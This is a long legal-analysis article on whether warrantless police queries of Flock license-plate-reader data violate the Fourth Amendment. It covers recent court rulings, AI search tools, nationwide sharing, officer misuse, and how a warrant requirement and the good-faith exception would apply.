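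Lewis had also heard a case of this kind before. He is the trial judge in *Slaybaugh*, according to the cover of the State of Georgia's brief in that appeal, and Slaybaugh had already lost in his court in July 2025. The November ruling therefore shows that *Kyle* did not change one judge's mind, but it is weaker evidence of how a judge new to the question would rule after *Chatrie*.

### Is *Kyle* the start of a trend?

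Law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate that license plate reader cameras are unconstitutional. He published the article on November 10, about two weeks before Lewis ruled the other way.

Sullum disagreed in October, writing that challenges to Flock still faced long odds. He pointed out that the day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit over San Jose's cameras, a result he considered much more typical. The San Jose case is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the plaintiffs relied on California's constitution, but it shows that *Kyle* has not made judges generally receptive to these lawsuits.

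The federal evidence favors Sullum. In more than 20 rulings before *Kyle*, federal trial courts sided with the police, and the Fifth Circuit did the same in *Porter*. State courts could make up the rest of Tokson's trend, but a defendant's win in a state trial court may not last, as Ronnie Church found in Virginia.

Tokson's best argument may be that nearly all of the rulings for the police came before *Chatrie*, so they don't show how judges will rule now that the Supreme Court has protected even two hours of phone records. Judges are already applying the decision beyond geofences. In August, a federal judge in Mississippi cited it when he held that warrants for tower dumps are unconstitutional general warrants, according to Smalley, but that case also involved phone records. The known federal rulings on warrantless queries of plate data since *Chatrie* include one for a driver, from Hill,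 and one for the police, from Lewis. That is too few to show a trend.

Public opposition may also matter a little. Tokson reports that more than 80 cities have canceled plate-reader contracts or declined to renew them, and that people in several cities have protested or vandalized the cameras. The *Katz* test depends on what expectations society accepts as reasonable, and Davis treated Virginia's law on plate readers as some evidence of that. The cancellations are similar evidence for Hill's view of those expectations. But other cities have kept their cameras, and some that canceled may have done so because of cost or distrust of Flock.

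Robert Frommer told Smalley that he expected *Kyle* to be "the first of many," though he has an interest in saying so because his organization represents the Norfolk drivers.

### Flock's response and the appeal

Flock correctly said that Hill's ruling went against "the overwhelming weight of authority," including several recent decisions in Oklahoma. It also said it expected an appeals court to overturn the ruling. Before *Kyle*, Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* went further, saying that courts had "uniformly" distinguished plate readers from the phone tracking in *Carpenter*, a claim the company can no longer make.

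The U.S. Attorney's Office is appealing to the Tenth Circuit, West reported on October 20. As of early December 2026, there was no known decision in the appeal and no sign that Hill had reconsidered her ruling. Federal law lets prosecutors appeal a suppression order before trial, and they have a strong reason to here because the drugs are central to their case.

For now, *Kyle* binds nobody outside the case. Other judges in Hill's courthouse don't have to follow it, and neither does Hill in future cases. The table compares *Kyle* with three other rulings from 2026.

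| Ruling | Was there a search? | Who has to follow it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Porter*, Fifth Circuit, March | No | Federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and later Fifth Circuit panels | Porter has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case |
| *Schmidt*, E.D. Virginia, January | No | No other court | Appeal in the Fourth Circuit |
| *Kyle*, N.D. Oklahoma, October | Yes | No other court | Appeal in the Tenth Circuit |
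| Lewis's ruling, M.D. Alabama, November | No | No other court | No known appeal |

Only *Porter* is binding precedent. Smith wrote in that opinion that police needed no warrant because using the plate reader was not a search, so a federal trial judge in Texas who agreed with Hill would have to distinguish the case. A judge in Kansas or Colorado can follow either Hill or Lewis until the Tenth Circuit rules. Its decision would bind federal trial courts in those states and in Oklahoma, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, but only on the questions it decides. If it rules only on the long traffic stop, the law on Flock queries will remain unsettled in all six states.

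Lewis may get an answer sooner, because *Slaybaugh* reached the Eleventh Circuit months before Hill ruled. If that court decides that 72 sightings in 21 days required a warrant, Lewis will have to follow it, whatever he thinks of *Kyle*.

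## Do AI search, nationwide sharing or private ownership change the answer?

Nearly every ruling so far has treated Flock as a set of cameras that read license plates. By late 2026, the company also sold software that looks for people and travel patterns, one query could reach cameras in dozens of states, and shopping centers and neighborhood associations owned some of those cameras. Judges have mostly left these features out of their analysis. In the Norfolk case, Judge Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia considered only what the city had installed and wrote in a footnote that anything else Flock offers was "not relevant to this case."

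### Searching by description and by pattern

Officers have long been able to search Flock by a car's make, color, damage or bumper stickers. In February 2025 the company announced FreeForm, which accepts searches in ordinary language, such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe" (Flock Safety, 2025). On Flock Safety's product page, *Flock FreeForm*, an operator with the Elk Grove police describes clicking once and getting three cars instead of looking through 6,000 sightings.

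Flock also sells tools that look for patterns in how cars move. The same press release set a March 2025 release date for two of them. Multi-State Insights alerts police when "suspect vehicles" have appeared in several states within 30 days, and Plate Swap Insights finds plates that have appeared on more than one vehicle. The ACLU describes another tool, Convoy Search, which finds vehicles that often travel together. No public count exists of how often police use any of these tools.

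Flock's Nova, which opened for early access in February 2025, connects plate data to a police department's dispatch records, case files and open-source intelligence. The Innocence Project and the Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law told the Fourth Circuit that Flock had also piloted a tool for linking cars to people, using commercial data and hacked or leaked data. They relied on a leak that the news site 404 Media reported in May 2025, which is evidence of a pilot but doesn't show that police can buy the tool today.

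Davis's answer to the jigsaw theory is that other sources, not the cameras, reveal a person's life. Nova matters most here because that answer is harder to defend when one screen shows the sightings, the owner's address and every police report that mentions the owner. The government could still argue that police lawfully held each file, and that under *Ellison* an officer may look up a registration without conducting a Fourth Amendment search.

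### Can studying a lawful photograph be a search?

Police have a good initial argument that AI search changes nothing, because an officer can look at a lawfully taken picture for as long as he likes, and software that finds a car's racing stripe only speeds up that work. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that federal inspectors did not conduct a search when they photographed a chemical plant from the air with a mapping camera, even though they could enlarge the pictures to show fine detail.

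But having something lawfully doesn't always give police the right to analyze it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated the laboratory test of a worker's urine as an invasion of privacy separate from collecting the sample. In *Riley v. California* (2014), police had properly taken a phone from a man they arrested, but the Court held that they needed a warrant to search it because of the phone's "vast quantities of personal information." Kagan cited *Riley* in *Chatrie*.

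The Baltimore decision is a better precedent for drivers than the cases about phones and urine samples, which, unlike a photograph of an intersection, hold private information from the start. In Baltimore, the Fourth Circuit objected to what police could do with pictures of places that anyone flying over could see.

What the analysis adds should therefore matter. When FreeForm finds three blue SUVs, it mostly adds speed. That speed is significant because Alito's concurrence in *Jones* relied on the cost of doing such work by hand, and few departments would pay someone to sort 6,000 photographs for a minor theft. Still, police have always looked for cars that match a witness's description, and learning that three cars match reveals very little about their owners.

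Convoy Search can reveal more. No single photograph shows that two people regularly travel together, and no officer on a corner would notice it. Pattern tools also weaken the argument that nobody has looked up drivers like Schmidt and Arrington. To find one plate on two vehicles, software has to compare records of cars that no officer has asked about. (Flock's phrase "suspect vehicles" leaves unclear whether police must name a car before Multi-State Insights examines its travels.)

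The government can reply that a hot list also checks every passing plate, and that a computer reveals nothing if it finds nothing and alerts nobody. That argument works for drivers the software doesn't flag, but it is weak for those it does, because an officer then knows something about their movements without having had any reason to look into them.

*Flock expands pre-crime policing from air travel to road travel* (2025), published by the civil liberties site Papers, Please!, objects mainly to police using Flock as a dragnet "intended to generate a basis for new suspicion" rather than to investigate a suspicion they already have. This distinction has some support in case law, because *Knotts* left open how the Fourth Amendment applies to dragnets.

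Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* describes an example of such suspicion from Brown County, Wisconsin. In April 2025, deputies there used Flock to trace a man's repeated trips into Michigan, where marijuana is legal. They cited the trips, along with a claimed smell of marijuana, as grounds to search his car. The man had an outstanding warrant, so using the cameras to find him was ordinary police work. But the query also returned a series of lawful trips, which the deputies treated as evidence.

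A court could address that problem without calling the analysis a search. It could hold that driving to another state proves nothing, as Hill did when she found that Alaniz had no reasonable suspicion to keep Kyle at the roadside. This would protect a driver whom police stop, but not one whose travel pattern an officer reviews without acting on it.

### People on foot

Flock has long said that its cameras don't track people. In June, KWQC (2026) carried an InvestigateTV report on company training videos that showed police tracking suspects "from location to location to location." The reporters also tested Condor, a Flock video camera that can pan, tilt and zoom. In a demonstration on a Georgia trail, the camera kept following a reporter as he changed direction, according to Guessing Headlights' *Investigators Say Flock's Own Training Videos Contradicts Its Claim*. Flock disputed that this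 amounted to tracking a person's movements in the broader sense.

Flock Safety sells the feature. Its product page, *Video Cameras*, lists both Guardian Mode, the setting that locked on to the reporter, and People Detection Alerts. 404 Media reports that Condor cameras can also zoom in on faces automatically. It found that Flock had left at least 60 of these cameras open to anyone on the internet, and one of its reporters stood at an intersection and watched himself on his phone.

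FreeForm can also search for people. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* describes search logs in which police looked for a "heavy-set male with a black and white hat" and a "person on skateboard," and sometimes specified a race. 404 Media counted at least hundreds of these searches. That is far fewer than the 230,000 searches in Norfolk alone, but some of the searches for people covered many hundreds of cameras at once.

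It's less clear how much the plate readers themselves are involved. Flock says the results of searches for people come from video feeds that a customer has enabled, and that FreeForm does not use facial recognition. Its chief executive told a Los Angeles station that a plate reader takes "a static picture of a car." But 404 Media's *Flock's CEO Says its ALPRs Don't Do Video* points out that the company had repeatedly announced otherwise, and Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, describes a Flock plan to let police request live feeds or 15-second clips from plate readers. A judge would need evidence of which settings the city had switched on.

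Several of the arguments that have won plate-reader cases don't apply to pedestrians. Calabrese's main reason for ruling against Sturdivant was that the law requires cars to display a number, but pedestrians don't have to display one. Flock's point that a plate doesn't show who was driving doesn't apply to a video of someone's face. In *Carpenter*, Roberts distinguished cars from phones because people get out of their cars. That distinction doesn't help the police either, because a camera aimed at a pedestrian records the person directly.

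The government could also argue that a video camera over a park is much more like the "security cameras" that Roberts did not call into question than a national plate database is, and that anyone on the trail could have watched the reporter walk by. Searches for people are also worse at building a history. A plate stays the same for years, so software can match the blue pickup on the 6th and the 20th, but a man in an orange vest on Monday may be wearing a gray coat on Tuesday. Tattoos are an exception, and police have searched for those. Without facial recognition, though, Flock would struggle to produce three weeks of one pedestrian's movements.

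Live video of crowds raises a different concern. In a Flock training session that 404 Media obtained, a presenter explained how an officer assigned to a "No Kings" protest could watch video "as that protest moves throughout the park." Kagan's worry about political rallies in *Chatrie* was that police could later find out who had attended. Watching live video of a crowd doesn't reveal that unless someone identifies the people in it.

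For now, Condor's capabilities do little to help a defendant caught by an ordinary plate query. He has a stronger argument if his own city combines its surveillance systems. In March 2026 the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) warned that proposals before the city council would put license plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones on one company's platform. A court that looks at the capabilities of the whole system, as Soyfer thinks *Chatrie* requires, would have to consider a car trip and the walk from the parking lot as parts of one record.

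### One query, 83,000 cameras

Flock lets each agency decide who else can search its cameras. An officer types a plate once, and the system checks every camera that any agency has shared with the officer's department. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2025) obtained documents showing that police in that state were sharing drivers' locations with a network of more than 7,000 agencies and organizations nationwide. Virginia restricted sharing in July 2025, and Norfolk can now share only with other agencies in the state.

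In the best-known nationwide query, the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched some 83,000 cameras in May 2025 for a woman who, the authorities said, had given herself an abortion. According to a 404 Media report that Sanders summarizes, the search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

Sheriff Adam King told 404 Media that the woman's family "was worried that she was going to bleed to death" and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. He denied trying to stop her from leaving the state for an abortion.

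Other evidence points to a criminal investigation. Records that EFF obtained give the reason for the search as "had an abortion, search for female" and refer to a "death investigation." The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) says a deputy ran the search at the request of the woman's abusive partner. Deputies could have been both worried about her safety and investigating her.

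Whether the search was legal depends on which purpose a court believes. If a woman was missing and bleeding, police could have searched under the emergency exception, even if historical searches otherwise require a warrant. If deputies were building a case, the exception would not apply once they knew she was safe. They would also have had trouble showing probable cause against her, because Texas's abortion ban exempts the pregnant woman from its penalties. No judge asked the sheriff's office for an explanation before the search, so it never had to choose between the two.

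Sharing plate data across state lines doesn't by itself violate the Fourth Amendment. Illinois can forbid its police to share the data for abortion cases, but the Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) that breaking a state's rules doesn't make a search or arrest unconstitutional. A state that wants to protect drivers from other states' investigations has to control its own cameras.

Flock announced a control of this kind in August 2026. Rankin and Lauer report that it will let customers choose which types of offense outside agencies can search their cameras for. The filter depends on officers labeling their searches honestly. The Texas search could have been labeled a welfare check, which would have been accurate by the sheriff's account.

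### Which network should a court measure?

Davis assessed Norfolk's own cameras. In *Kyle*, Hill looked at the data the deputy received, which came from several states. A court could also count every camera an officer can search. *Chatrie* gives some support for that approach, because Kagan was troubled by what the government "can access" and not only by the two hours of data it obtained.

But the national total overstates how much police can learn about most people. The United States has about 4.2 million miles of public road, so 120,000 cameras is roughly one for every 35 miles. Norfolk has about one for every 10 miles. Sharing lets police follow a car farther when it travels, but it doesn't fill the gaps in coverage near the driver's home, so someone who never leaves Norfolk is recorded no more often because a Texas deputy can search cameras in Illinois.

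Counting only sightings by Norfolk's own cameras, on the other hand, would understate what Norfolk police could learn about Arrington. Flock cameras across the region recorded her more than twice as often as Norfolk's did. Like millions of people, she lives in one city and works in another, and a detective who can see both sets of records has no reason to search only Norfolk's.

A sensible measure would include every camera that the officer could search and that the driver might plausibly have passed. For Arrington, that means the region's cameras, to the extent their owners share them. For Kyle, it means the cameras along the highways between Oklahoma and California. This measure would be harder to apply than counting a city's cameras, because sharing settings change and cities don't always know what theirs are. In Pflugerville, Texas, officials covered their cameras in 2026 after a resident's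 records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access, according to the Institute for Justice. But investigators can work out the reach of a particular query afterward, as the figure of 83,000 shows.

### Does it matter that Flock is a private company?

The Fourth Amendment limits the government, not private parties. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office. If Flock were collecting license plate data for its own purposes and offering it to the police, officials might argue that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to the cameras.

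The Fourth Amendment does apply when a private party acts as the government's agent. Courts look at how far officials encouraged, directed or took part in what the company did. In *Skinner*, the railroads ran the drug tests, and some of the federal rules let them decide whether to test. The Court applied the Fourth Amendment anyway, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted to share the results.

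A city's Flock cameras meet that test easily. Norfolk pays for the cameras and chose where to put them, and their purpose under its contract is investigating crime. Writing for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a property-rights law firm, Peikoff (2026) concludes in *A can of spray paint is not an argument* that what Flock collects for a city, "the government searches and collects." Davis simply called the cameras the defendants' own.

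Flock's statement that its customers own the data helps both sides. It helps the drivers because it makes it nearly impossible to claim that the company photographs Norfolk's drivers for its own purposes. But it also lets police argue that an officer who runs a query is only reading the department's own records, which usually doesn't require a warrant. The drivers must then argue that the police should not have been able to collect the records this way, or that the Baltimore police were also looking at images made for them.

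Ownership is a problem for Peikoff's other argument, that drivers should follow Gorsuch's property approach. She reasons that a license plate, which the government makes people attach to their cars, becomes equivalent to the tracker in *Jones* once cameras read it everywhere. But no officer touches the car to read its plate, and a log that belongs to the city of Norfolk isn't obviously Schmidt's paper or effect.

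The third-party doctrine still does little to help the police's case. Kagan wrote that people don't truly share information unless they want the other party "to see or use it," and most drivers don't know which poles carry Flock's cameras.

### Cameras that belong to the neighbors

It is harder to decide whether a camera's owner acts as a government agent when a homeowners association or a strip mall buys the camera. In Norfolk, parties other than the police operate about a fifth of the Flock cameras that police can search, and they share the data voluntarily.

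Suppose an association's treasurer looks through last night's pictures after a burglary, finds the blue pickup and emails the photograph to a detective. Under the private-search rule, the detective can look at it without a warrant. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents, and the Court held that the agents could examine what the employees had already seen.

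The rule covers only what the private party has already uncovered. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a company received boxes of film by mistake, and its employees read the labels and called the FBI. Agents then ran the films through a projector without a warrant. The Court overturned the convictions without a majority opinion.

That limit matters when a detective queries the association's camera directly. Nobody on the board has ever listed the pickup's trips, so the detective isn't repeating a private search. The table shows how the arguments differ.

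| Who owns the camera | How police get the sighting | Whose act was the photographing? | Does the private-search rule cover the police? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city | An officer runs a query | The government's, through a contractor | No |
| A neighborhood association | A resident finds a photo and sends it in | Private | Yes, for that photo |
| A neighborhood association | An officer queries the shared camera | Probably private, unless police arranged the purchase or chose the site | Only for what the owner had already looked at |

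The last row is of limited help to drivers. Even when the private-search rule doesn't apply, they still have to show that the query invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Unlike the film in *Walter*, which came in sealed boxes, the pickup was on a public street.

Private ownership doesn't settle the question in favor of the police. Phone companies and Google are private too, yet the Court found a search when the government obtained location data they had collected for their own business. In both of those cases, however, police used a legal order to make a company hand over records, while Flock's private customers volunteer theirs. The Court has not decided whether that difference matters. The same uncertainty applies to police purchases from data brokers, which Stanley calls an end run around the law. The House passed a bill in 2024 to stop those purchases, but the Senate did not pass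 it.

The Fourth Amendment can also apply to private camera owners if they act on behalf of the police. The ACLU argues that people who buy Flock cameras are effectively installing surveillance devices for the authorities as well as for themselves. A court would ask whether officers recruited the association, chose the camera's location or helped pay for it. If officers only accepted an offer to share, *Skinner* probably doesn't apply to the association.

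### Officers who looked up their exes

In 2024 a police chief in Georgia kept texting a former girlfriend about her trips to the store, to the doctor and on a date. She had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. He eventually told her he was using Flock. Search logs showed he had looked up her plate and her teenage daughter's about 600 times. Police arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

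The case comes from a Washington Post investigation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). The reporters found that authorities had charged at least 50 law enforcement officers with misusing plate readers or accused them of it. Of these cases, 46 involved Flock's system. In 26, investigators said the officers were spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

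Those figures date from early August and are already too low. By early December, the Institute for Justice's database listed 279 incidents, dozens of them from September and October. The Institute is suing over the cameras, and its count is broader, including wrongful stops, camera errors and cases with few details, so not all 279 incidents involve stalking. The database also includes an Indiana deputy who faces more than 400 felony charges over some 6,000 searches and a Texas officer indicted by a grand jury on 100 counts.

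Flock says that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. Based on the Post's numbers, about one in 3,000 users has been accused. The true rate of misuse is surely higher, because the count includes only people who were caught, which can take a long time. A Florida officer arrested in August 2026 had searched for his estranged wife's car without authorization more than 700 times over 21 months, according to Fortune (2026).

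Misuse is hard to detect from the search logs. In Norfolk, three entries ("cj," "stolen" and "inv") made up nearly a third of the 230,000 stated reasons, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. A Wisconsin officer accused of checking whether his girlfriend had driven to an abortion clinic labeled his searches "welfare." Automatic audits may catch more misuse. Savannah fired six police employees in August after Flock's voluntary audit tool exposed misuse, and Flock plans to make the tool mandatory by January.

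### When does misuse bear on the Constitution?

Misuse alone doesn't show that a query is a Fourth Amendment search. An officer's bad motive can't make a lawful look unlawful, and the Supreme Court said much the same about traffic stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Ian Adams, a criminologist whom Rankin and Lauer interviewed, notes that officers have also run "curiosity searches" in the FBI's criminal records system. If abuse were enough, police would need a warrant to query any of their databases, even for the registration check in *Ellison*. When a department forbids personal searches and fires an officer for running one, the episode mainly shows that he broke a rule.

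The wrongful stops in the Institute for Justice's database raise a separate issue. If police hold a driver at gunpoint over a misread plate, the driver can object to the stop as a seizure, whether or not police needed a warrant to search Flock's database.

The stalking cases are much more useful as evidence of what plate data reveals. Davis thought Norfolk's cameras had too many blind spots to expose a person's life. The Georgia chief's network was also sparse, with two cameras in the downtown where his former girlfriend lived and others covering a gas station and the road to her supermarket. At least once he guessed wrong and accused her of visiting a man she had not gone to see. But because he knew her habits, a few sightings were enough for him to follow her life from 15 miles away.

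A judge who accepts Davis's test could answer that the chief never had "the whole, or nearly the whole," of her movements. That would be true, but it makes the test look worse. The test doesn't cover the partial record that the chief used to harm her, only a complete or nearly complete one, which hardly anyone would need for that purpose.

Misuse also bears on the purpose of the Fourth Amendment. Kagan wrote that the Amendment secures the privacies of life against "arbitrary power," and Sotomayor asked in *Jones* whether police should have a tool so open to misuse without oversight from another branch. If a plate query isn't a search, the Amendment doesn't require an officer to have a reason for it, whether he is investigating a crime or stalking someone. A stalking victim then has to rely on state criminal law, which failed in one Idaho case. A sheriff there searched for his wife's car several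 times a day and said he was testing the system's reliability. The attorney general declined to charge him, explaining that misuse of plate readers is not a standalone crime in Idaho.

Defenders of the current system can fairly reply that most states have managed to prosecute, and that a warrant rule wouldn't stop an officer who is willing to lie. The officers in these cases already had to give a reason for searching, and they made one up. A warrant requirement would have stopped them only if the software blocked historical queries until a judge had signed a warrant.

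## What would a warrant rule require, and what happens to the evidence?

If the Supreme Court agreed with Judge Hill that a historical query is a search, a detective would normally need a warrant to look up the blue pickup's past sightings. In many investigations a judge could approve the warrant quickly, but in some no judge could properly sign it. Even if drivers whose plates police had already looked up won the legal argument, courts might still allow the evidence against them.

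### What a plate warrant would have to state

The government argued in *Karo* that officers couldn't get a warrant for a beeper because they didn't know where it would go. The Supreme Court answered that officers could describe the object that held the beeper, the circumstances that made them want to track it, and for how long they wanted to track it. The Court cited that passage in *Chatrie* when it explained that a warrant must limit the area and time period of a search.

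A warrant for the pickup could follow the same pattern. It would give the plate number, or describe the vehicle if the number is unknown, and list the dates and cameras officers may search. The detective would swear to facts showing why the pickup's location on those dates matters to the case.

Under *Chatrie*, a judge would need to find a fair probability that the database holds the records and that the records would help police catch or convict someone. The first finding could be hard to make in a city with few cameras. Norfolk's cameras did not record Arrington's car at all on nearly two-thirds of days, so a request for one random day would more likely than not return nothing. But a fair probability can be below 50 percent, and a detective can improve the odds by choosing cameras on a burglar's likely getaway routes.

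| | One known plate | Every car near the scene |
|---|---|---|
| What officers may look for | Sightings of the pickup | Sightings of all vehicles, or of those that fit a description |
| Period | The hours around the crime | The shortest period in which the crime could have happened |
| Area | Cameras the pickup could plausibly have passed | Named cameras on the streets around the house |
| Reason to expect evidence | Facts linking this pickup to the crime | Facts suggesting that the burglar drove past a camera |
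| Other people affected | Anyone else who drives the pickup | Everyone who drove past |

A query for every car is harder to authorize because the police have no suspect. They may be able to show that one record in the results probably belongs to the burglar, but they know nothing about the other drivers.

Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, told the Supreme Court that this problem doesn't invalidate a geofence warrant if its limits on time and space are tight enough. His brief cites *Andresen v. Maryland* (1976), in which the Court accepted that officers looking for particular papers will have to glance at some innocent ones. The ACLU, by contrast, argued in *Chatrie* that geofence warrants turn bystanders into suspects. *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) gives that argument some support. In that case, police had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, and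 the Court held that the warrant didn't let them search the customers too.

Kerr's analogy is better because reading a plate record is more like looking through a filing cabinet than searching someone's pockets. But a judge who had already ruled that plate histories are private would find it awkward to treat several hundred strangers' records as innocent papers that police may look through to find the relevant ones.

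### What the Fourth Circuit still has to decide

The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the police had probable cause to get data on every phone near the credit union, and whether the warrant properly controlled the two later steps, in which officers narrowed the list with almost no criteria to follow.

Justice Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held those later steps unconstitutional. She pointed out that the officers had first asked for more data on all 19 phones and cut the number only because Google insisted. For three of the nine phones they settled on, the data showed trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Kerr defended the first step but was unsure about the second. According to a summary of his brief in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), it isn't clear that the Fourth Amendment allows warrants with several stages at all.

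The later steps would be a bigger problem with plate data. Google's first results were anonymous, but police can trace a plate number directly to the car's registered owner. Officers also had to get the data from Google, which could object, whereas a detective with a Flock login searches the department's own records and nobody outside the department can object. A judge would have to write the limits into the warrant, perhaps by requiring the detective to come back to the judge before looking up any car's owner or earlier trips.

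The Fourth Circuit has scheduled argument in the remanded geofence warrant case (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026), but no ruling was known as of early December 2026. A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the court to find the warrant too broad (Law360, *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants*). The UNC School of Government wrote in July that nobody yet knew whether police could draft a valid geofence warrant.

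The Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Smith* (2024) that geofence warrants are general warrants, which the Fourth Amendment forbids, as Chatrie's lawyers noted in their *Reply Brief* (2025). The same court held in *Porter* that using Gautier's plate readers wasn't a search, so police in Texas now need no warrant for a list of every car near a crime. If the court decided that using plate readers was a search and applied *Smith* to them, police would need a warrant for that list and be unable to get one.

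### Searches that might not need a warrant

A warrant rule would still let police search plate data without a warrant in an emergency. Kagan wrote in a footnote in *Chatrie* that police may run a geofence search without a warrant when the need is "so compelling" that doing so is reasonable. Roberts had made the same point about phone records in *Carpenter*, giving bomb threats, active shootings and child abductions as examples. Nothing about plate data would justify a stricter rule.

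Police sometimes also rely on the emergency exception to stop evidence from disappearing. The automatic deletion of plate records is a weak argument for using it. Even if a detective has no time to find a judge on the 20th day of Norfolk's 21-day retention period, the department can save the records without reading them and then apply for a warrant.

Police could probably also keep using hot-list alerts for stolen cars without a warrant. The owner has asked the police to find the car, and a thief can't reasonably expect privacy in its movements. The check also reveals nothing about drivers whose plates don't match. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop wasn't a search because it could reveal only contraband. The comparison is imperfect because hot lists contain mistakes and a missing person isn't contraband, but an alert without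 storage is similarly limited in what it reveals. If the alert is for someone with an outstanding arrest warrant, as in *Porter*, a judge has usually already found probable cause to arrest that person.

Those arguments don't cover a suspect whose car is on a custom list for a month. A court that required a warrant for a historical query would have trouble explaining why police could receive those alerts without one.

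Short queries are the hardest to classify under a warrant rule. In *Martin*, the 2024 Richmond case, the judge ruled for the police because the database held only three photographs of the defendant's car from a 30-day period, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough*. The judge limited the ruling to those facts. But the query covered a month, and officers couldn't rely on an exception that depended on how few photographs a query returned.

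An exception based on the dates requested, such as one for any single day, would at least be clear in advance. Kagan rejected that approach for phones, partly because officers could choose the hours that mattered most. A court that wanted to preserve *Knotts* could reasonably accept that weakness for cars.

Courts could instead require only reasonable suspicion. That standard would have barred the Tulsa County deputy's search, since a California plate isn't a specific sign of any crime. But Roberts rejected a similar compromise in *Carpenter*, holding that the Stored Communications Act's "reasonable grounds" standard fell well short of what a warrant requires. Courts do allow some searches on reasonable suspicion, such as a pat-down for weapons, but they usually cite a danger to officers or another purpose beyond collecting evidence. Legislatures have more freedom to choose this standard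 for queries the Constitution doesn't cover.

### Three investigations

A witness sees a man force a child into the blue pickup at 4:10 p.m. and remembers half the plate. Police can immediately search every camera in the region without a warrant, both for the last hour and for sightings from last week that might show where the driver lives. The emergency justifies both searches because either could save the child.

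The emergency ends when police find the child. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), police used a shooting to justify a four-day search of an apartment, and the Court held that a warrantless search must stay within the emergency that justified it. If prosecutors later want two more weeks of camera sightings to show that the man had been watching the school, the detective should get a warrant, which would be easy to do.

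Suppose police want a month of camera sightings of a named suspect's pickup. Three houses were burgled on the evenings of the 3rd, the 11th and the 20th. A neighbor at one of them saw the pickup, and its owner has since pawned a stolen laptop. That is probably enough for a warrant, but it may not justify a full month of sightings. A judge might allow six hours around each burglary, or 18 of the month's 720 hours. The results would then leave out the owner's morning trips to the cancer center and the Friday prayers, but might still include a Wednesday night on Elm Street.

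The detective could ask for more and explain why. If the burglar seems to have visited each street beforehand, the days before each burglary are relevant too. In *McCarthy*, police suspected regular drug deliveries, so the pattern of trips was the evidence. A judge could sensibly approve the whole period in a case like that.

**All cars near a burglary.** A family comes home at 11 p.m. to find that someone has broken in since 7 p.m. Nobody saw anything. The nearest intersection has four cameras, and Flock's national figures work out to about 230 plate reads per camera per hour, so four hours of records would contain roughly 3,700 reads. A residential street at night is probably quieter than average, but even a tenth of that would be far more than the 19 phones Google reported in *Chatrie*.

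Additional facts could make this request much more reasonable. If an alarm went off at 9:42 p.m. and police asked for ten minutes of records, the same average would give about 150 reads. If a neighbor had also seen a blue pickup, the detective could ask only for blue pickups, and the request would be close to one for a known vehicle. A judge outside the Fifth Circuit might well sign a warrant for that narrower request. The four-hour request would be very hard to defend, and without evidence that the burglar came by car, it might fail even the basic probable cause test.

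### Winning the argument and losing the motion

Courts suppress evidence to discourage police from breaking the rules, not to compensate the defendant. If an officer had good reason to think a search was legal, the Supreme Court sees little misconduct to discourage. A defendant can therefore prove that the police violated the Fourth Amendment and still be convicted with the evidence from that search.

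A defendant can win a Fourth Amendment ruling and still have his convictions upheld. After the Supreme Court ruled for Timothy Carpenter in 2018, the Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions because the FBI had reasonably relied on the Stored Communications Act. Chatrie may also win the ruling but not the case. The trial judge found that the warrant in his case plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence, and the Supreme Court told the Fourth Circuit to reconsider that issue.

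*United States v. Leon* (1984) set the rule for evidence found under a warrant that is later ruled invalid. Police in Burbank, California, found drugs in a search a judge had approved, but courts later decided that the officer's sworn statement hadn't established probable cause. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs, reasoning that the mistake was the judge's and that punishing the officers for it would deter nobody. Officers lose this protection if they mislead the judge, if the judge approves the warrant without independently reviewing it, or if the warrant has so little support or is so vague that no reasonable officer would trust it.

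New technology tends to help the police under *Leon*'s good-faith exception. When the Fourth Circuit split over *Chatrie* in 2025, Chief Judge Albert Diaz would have admitted the evidence partly because no court had ruled on geofence warrants when the detective applied for one, according to EDRM's *En Banc Fourth Circuit Geofence Decision is Splintered*. The Fifth Circuit also applied the exception in *Smith*, so the defendants did not benefit from its sweeping ruling. But in *United States v. Fuentes* (2025), a federal judge in eastern Oklahoma suppressed the results of a geofence warrant that looked like "a slipshod effort," according to *E.D.Okla.: Geofence warrant held 4A violation with no GFE*.

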